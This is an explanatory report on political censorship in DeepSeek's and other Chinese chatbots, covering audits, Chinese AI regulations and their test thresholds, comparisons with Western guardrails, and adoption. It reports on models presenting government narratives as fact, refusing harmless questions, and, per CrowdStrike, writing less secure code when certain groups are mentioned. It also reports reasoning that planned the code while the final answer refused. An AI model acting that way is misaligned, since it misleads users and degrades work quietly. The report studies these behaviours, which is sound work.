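In July, NewsGuard tested five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread that year. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the chatbots together failed to debunk the claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. About a third of these failures were non-answers, and in the rest the chatbots repeated the claim. NewsGuard concluded that language made little difference, which seems to contradict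 SpeechMap's result. But seven of the ten claims concerned Taiwan, where Chinese models tend to hold to the official position in any language, and averaging five chatbots could hide a larger difference in one of them. When asked in Mandarin about a recall election, DeepSeek's chatbot called it a local affair of "the Taiwan region of China" and declined to comment.

That September, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own evaluation, which compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption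 Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

The rates behind "four times as many" are lower than the phrase suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's rate of agreement with misleading CCP talking points as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 was fairly close to its American competitors. A flat refusal presumably doesn't count as agreement, so these low rates don't show that the other answers were full and frank.

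CAISI had a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to look for Chinese influence in these models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by announcing that "American AI dominates". CAISI described the results as preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. But its main finding about language agrees with that of SpeechMap, which was not working for the government.

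In December 2025, CAISI published another test with more questions, so its scores are not comparable with September's. In Chinese, R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking each agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

### What changed in 2026

Early examples of DeepSeek repeating Chinese government statements in answers about other countries came from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, from its 2026 report, the agency describes asking DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine. China's official talking points made up about 80% of the answer, although the question had not mentioned China. When asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians, DeepSeek said it could not answer.

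The report is a government threat assessment rather than an experiment. It doesn't give the number of questions, the model tested, or the method for choosing examples. It concludes that Beijing is using DeepSeek to spread a distorted view of the world in the West. But the answers could equally be a side effect of training meant for users in China, and examples like these can't show which explanation is right.

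The Estonian report inspired a proper test by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, published as *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). In April 2026, CEIAS asked DeepSeek V3.2 and three other Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from food to political opposition. It used Claude to score how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards China. On the ten most sensitive subjects, official Chinese material replaced much or all of V3.2's answer 35% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Mandarin.

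The subject of a question mattered much more than the country it concerned. A question about human rights in Estonia could set off the official language, while questions about food and geography mostly got ordinary answers. Taiwan was the exception, and V3.2 failed to give a useful answer to 90% of the questions about it.

CEIAS asked V3.2 each question only once in each language, through OpenRouter, whose hosts may have added their own instructions. The result therefore shows what an OpenRouter user would have seen, which may differ from the model's answers without added instructions. Even so, it supports the Estonian examples much better than the intelligence report did.

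DeepSeek's next major model was V4. In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of V4 Pro's capabilities and cost but reported no test of censorship. The evidence on censorship in V4 comes from companies, some of which benefit if Chinese models look bad.

Aleph Alpha, one of them, sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and businesses, in competition with Chinese models. According to Jarvis AI, its September 2026 benchmark asked six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot 967 handpicked questions on subjects sensitive in China. An automated judge rated 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, a French model. Since 30% of Claude's answers also failed, "not balanced" must cover a good deal besides CCP censorship.

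V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, whereas R1 had mostly given official statements and seldom refused outright. In October 2026, Ozerov also found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and more often endorsed Beijing's position. The tests used different questions, so they cannot show how much more often V4 refuses than R1 did. If Aleph Alpha used DeepSeek's own API, a filter may have produced some of the refusals.

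The change makes it harder to say whether DeepSeek's models have become more or less censored. Ozerov scores how far each answer leans towards China, and readers of the charts can choose to count refusals as neutral, as pro-China or not at all. A model that refuses most sensitive questions can look moderate or extreme depending on that choice. Jarvis AI argues that a refusal is easier to recognise than a long answer full of official phrases. That seems right, although a user who wants to know what happened in 1989 learns nothing from a refusal.

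In Ozerov's tests, Chinese models generally leaned less towards Beijing when told that an American company was using them. They also usually refused less and endorsed fewer official positions when running inside software for coding agents. Testing a model with questions alone may therefore overstate the censorship a business would encounter.

NewsGuard's August 2026 audit tested seven Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, in English only. They failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). *Пользуетесь DeepSeek вместо ChatGPT?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots gave non-answers 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%, and that 88% of the Chinese chatbots' non-answers concerned Taiwan. The difference in non-answers accounts for about four-fifths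 of the gap in failure rates.

Averages like these are weak evidence about DeepSeek in particular, because results varied widely among the Chinese chatbots. MiniMax debunked 85% of the claims and never refused, while Baidu's chatbot repeated falsehoods 60% of the time. NewsGuard changed both the chatbots and the claims between tests, so the fall in the failure rate from 60% in July 2025 to 53% doesn't establish a trend. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since its tests draw on a proprietary database of false claims.

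### Government restrictions and insecure code

Governments that restricted DeepSeek mostly gave reasons other than censorship. Lin and Sadeghi report that the Czech and Italian governments cited national security and privacy, and that German officials urged app stores to remove the app. In the United States, the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the app in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) of sending data to China and creating security weaknesses, and listed censorship as a separate complaint.

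Censorship and data privacy need different remedies. A company that runs R1 on its own computers does not have to send its data to DeepSeek, but it still gets the canned answers. Retraining the model to discuss Tiananmen does not make the app more private.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, did find a link between political subjects and the security of R1's code. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 without DeepSeek's filters and gave it 50 programming tasks. It varied the instructions before each task in 121 ways, for example by adding that the code was for a financial institution or that the customer was based in Taiwan. None of these details was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, and an AI judge rated the security of the code. The judge agreed with a human reviewer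 on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

With no such details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each version of the instructions produced about 250 answers, so the difference is only about 20 answers, and this was apparently one of the most extreme of the 121 versions. The result is fairly weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These findings are more convincing, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the overall rates.

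R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. Qiu and colleagues had seen a similar gap between reasoning and answer on DeepSeek's API. CrowdStrike's tests, unlike theirs, had no filter in place, so the model itself must have produced the refusal.

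CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the CCP's line taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association made its code worse. It did not test this explanation, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Researchers have seen a comparable effect in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour elsewhere. They call this emergent misalignment.

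One of CrowdStrike's own results is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The company ran the same tests on the largest distilled Llama model and found similar effects, often stronger than in R1, even though Naseh and colleagues had found that this model gave almost no canned answers or refusals. Either the distilled model picked up R1's associations but not its censorship, or something other than political training made the code worse.

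## Did Chinese law require the refusals, and how do they compare with Western guardrails?

Chinese law required DeepSeek to restrict what its chatbot told people in mainland China. The rules specific to generative AI did not require this for users in other countries, but DeepSeek also restricted the answers they received.

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the CCP's official list of national and civic virtues. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many Western companies restrict as well. The article doesn't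 name Tiananmen, Taiwan or Xi, but "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any criticism of the government.

Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, report it and correct the model through further training. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections.

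### The tests behind the rules

The Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) sets out the assessment that companies carry out when they file a service. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published this technical document on 29 February 2024, so it was in use when DeepSeek's app became popular.

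The document lists 31 risks, starting with the content that Article 4 prohibits. A company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight risks to socialist values. It also needs at least 2,000 questions to test whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. Each test uses at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the risks.

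In a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each on the model. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These rates are requirements. TC260 only recommends the totals of 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, and its recommendations don't affect the overall result of an assessment.

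Companies write the questions and keywords themselves, and may also carry out the assessment. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, explains that Beijing gives guidance on specific cases but no comprehensive list of banned terms. It can also hold companies liable for content they did not know was illegal. Companies unsure where the limit lies therefore have a reason to block too much.

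A national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the same thresholds, though the refusal rates are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The appendix also calls for test questions in every language a service supports. DeepSeek is listed as one of the drafters, which it was not in 2024. The standard came too late to explain the refusals of January 2025, but it may have influenced later models.

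The tests help explain why DeepSeek's blocking was in both the app and the model. TC260 requires companies to filter users' questions with keywords and other tools. But the 90% test applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so an output filter cannot help a company pass, and the company has to change the model. A model can pass even if up to 10% of its test answers contain prohibited content, and an output filter can catch some of this kind of content before users read it.

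The limit on refusals may also explain why R1 gave so many official statements. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, geography and history, among other subjects, so a model that refused everything on these subjects would fail. A statement that Taiwan has always been part of China is not a refusal and contains nothing that Article 4 prohibits, so it would presumably pass. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 seldom refused outright, which fits this explanation. But DeepSeek's test questions and results are not public, so the explanation is an inference from the rules.

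### Users outside mainland China

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads the clause the same way and notes that it leaves out research and internal use. Article 20 deals with foreign services that reach China, but no article deals with Chinese services that reach other countries. TC260-003 has the same scope, and its translators note that the Chinese wording does not include Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. The 2025 standard defines an AI service without mentioning China's borders, but it supports filing under the Measures, whose scope has not changed.

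The Measures cover APIs as well as chatbots, but they do not mention publishing a model's weights. Someone in Berlin who downloads R1 and runs it at home is not using a service that DeepSeek provides to the Chinese public. The 2025 standard requires a keyword filter for models that run on users' own devices, but only when a company offers such a model as a service.

DeepSeek's filters nevertheless applied to foreign users, as Ablove and colleagues found in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The site connected users in all three places to the same two server addresses, so DeepSeek was probably running one service for all of them. Ablove and colleagues report no test from mainland China, where the filters may have been stricter. DeepSeek could have treated foreign users differently. The messaging app WeChat had one censorship policy for China and another for the rest of the world, according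 to a 2016 study that Ablove and colleagues cite.

So the law can explain why DeepSeek built filters and trained R1 to give official statements. But the Measures did not require DeepSeek to apply the filters abroad or to publish the censored version of R1 for anyone to download.

DeepSeek has not given its reasons, so these are guesses. It may have wanted to avoid the expense of running two versions. It may also have worried that frank answers given abroad would spread in China, where its staff and offices are and where other laws apply to it. Another possible reason, for the published weights, is that TC260 requires Chinese companies that build public services on another company's model to use one that has gone through filing, so an uncensored R1 would have been less useful to businesses in China.

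American companies have also applied Chinese restrictions outside China. Batke and Edelson report that, as of 2022, Microsoft's search engine Bing kept terms that Beijing considers sensitive out of its automatic suggestions even for users in the United States and Canada.

### Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and American models

If the government's rules cause the refusals, Chinese models should refuse far more often than others on the subjects that the government censors. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

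When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Most of the models dated from 2023, but Pan and Xu tested both DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025, so the fairest comparison for DeepSeek is with GPT-4o, which refused none of the questions.

DeepSeek's model also had the highest share of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu counted refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". A reply that gave an official statement would not normally count as a refusal, so the 36% refusal rate probably understates how much DeepSeek's model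 censored.

Separating deliberate restriction from the effects of training text was harder. Chinese censors have deleted so much about protests and dissidents that a model trained on Chinese web pages might lack information about them. If missing text were the cause, models should do much worse in Chinese than in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

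Pan and Xu also examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly or on which the government has a well-known position. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. This is good evidence that Chinese models didn't refuse because they were less capable or because their customers wanted something different, since either would have affected answers to all the questions. It is weaker evidence against the training-text explanation, because censors had deleted text about the subjects of the other 115 questions. The comparison of languages is more useful for testing that explanation, since those subjects are easy to read about in English.

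ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one from before the Measures took effect. This suggests that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its origins in academic research may have made it more open. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Training text probably contributes too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested. Still, Pan and Xu's results, together with the evidence that R1 had the information and skipped its reasoning, make deliberate restriction by far the most likely main cause.

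### Are these refusals different from Western ones?

Every major chatbot refuses some requests, and its maker decides which. One could still argue that DeepSeek did nothing unusual when its chatbot refused to discuss Tiananmen, because American companies also follow local values and laws when their chatbots refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Batke and Edelson, who are critical of Chinese censorship, agree that platforms all over the world censor content to comply with local law. In their view, the Chinese rules stand out because the list of illegal content is so long and vague.

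An obvious difference is that bomb-making instructions, unlike facts about a massacre 36 years ago, can help someone kill people. Naseh and colleagues make a related distinction. They call refusals "global censorship" when R1 shares them with models such as OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, for example on weapons, hacking and child abuse. They call restrictions that most other models do not have "local censorship". This distinction works well for sorting prompts such as Webster's.

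The comparison is less useful for testing whether a refusal is justified. All the models in it are American, and R1's silence on Tiananmen would look like normal industry practice if R1 were compared with Baidu's chatbot, Kimi and Qwen instead. A refusal can also be wrong even if every company's chatbot makes it.

Western chatbots have also withheld public facts. During the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about candidates and voting, and Gemini referred users to Google Search instead. This meets Naseh and colleagues' definition of local censorship if other chatbots answered the same questions. The facts were harmless and easy to find, so what a chatbot withholds does not clearly distinguish DeepSeek from its Western competitors.

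But Gemini did not give one party's account of the election instead, whereas R1 usually answered with the CCP's account. DeepSeek's models also treated politicians differently depending on their country. A small version of R1 that Fortune tested would not say whether Xi had done anything bad, but it readily answered the same question about Trump, which a general rule against judging politicians would also have blocked.

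Another difference is who makes the rule. Batke and Edelson count a company's restriction as censorship if the government asks for it, formally or informally, and threatens real consequences for refusing. If the company acts on its own rules, they call it content moderation. By this definition, Google's election policy was content moderation, while DeepSeek's restrictions in mainland China were censorship. DeepSeek's restrictions abroad are harder to classify, because the Measures did not require them and outsiders can't tell whether officials informally demanded them.

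The chatbots also differed in how much users could tell about what was withheld. Gemini's users knew that it was declining to answer and where else to look. DeepSeek's users could see that an answer had vanished, but the message about the app's "current scope" gave no reason. The official statements gave no sign that anything was missing. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao, but an ordinary tourist would not have known why.

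People in mainland China have little chance of challenging the rules. Articles 15 and 18 of the Measures let them complain about AI services, and TC260 requires companies to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or seeking illegal content. But it is hard to argue for removing a subject from a secret list. Batke and Edelson point out that the government cannot publicly list Tiananmen as a banned topic without undermining its effort to make people forget it. Switching to another registered chatbot doesn't help much because the same law applies to all of them, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

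This difference almost disappears for users abroad, who could leave DeepSeek's app for another chatbot as easily as Gemini's users could. They could also download R1 and retrain it, as Perplexity did, which Google does not allow anyone to do with Gemini. Foreign users can most fairly complain that the answers presented a government's position as fact without attributing it.

### American policy on political slant in AI

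In July 2025 the United States government set political conditions of its own. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with CCP talking points, which led to CAISI's evaluations. It also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's framework for managing AI risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

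On 23 July, the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order to put the purchasing rule into effect. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI.

The order's justification is that the government is acting as a customer. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private companies' models do, but agencies have a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Trump said more bluntly that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the purchasing rule could deepen partisan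 divisions and alienate Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias.

The American order differs from the Chinese Measures much more in its penalties than in its wording. The Measures, too, ask companies to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. But an American company that ignores the order loses government contracts and can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that ignores the Measures can lose the right to offer its chatbot to the public.

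That is a large difference, but the order may still not be neutral, because a government that demands neutrality while calling one ideology destructive is deciding what counts as neutral. The conditions could also affect private users if companies find it easier to train one model for all their customers, as DeepSeek apparently did.

### Has censorship held back adoption?

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have shown that Chinese chatbots can compete with Western ones despite censorship. Many people who follow Chinese technology expected censorship to prevent this when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023.

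Usage figures support ChinaFile. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) analysed visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. In the two months after R1's release, visits to Chinese chatbots rose by 460% and their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13%, according to RAND (2026), the research institute that published the study. Their share passed 20% in 11 countries. The gains were largest in developing countries and in those with close ties to China.

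Price seems to explain much of this. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, says R1 and V3 are appealing because they are free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about developing countries, where the lack of a subscription fee matters more, according to AM 590 The Answer (*DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*).

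These figures show that Chinese models can spread widely despite censorship, but not how much faster the models would have spread without it. Website visits also leave out people who use downloaded models, including companies building products, which are among the customers with most reason to care about a model's answers.

Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that 71% of American and 87% of EU respondents to a 2025 survey were willing to use Chinese models. More than half in both places would do so only if the models ran on computers outside Chinese control, but running R1 on such computers would not change the answers it was trained to give.

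People may also use Chinese models without choosing them, because other companies build products on them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant, so Europeans could encounter it in products with no visible connection to China. Perplexity had more success stopping R1's refusals, but a small company that adopts a model because it is free may never try.
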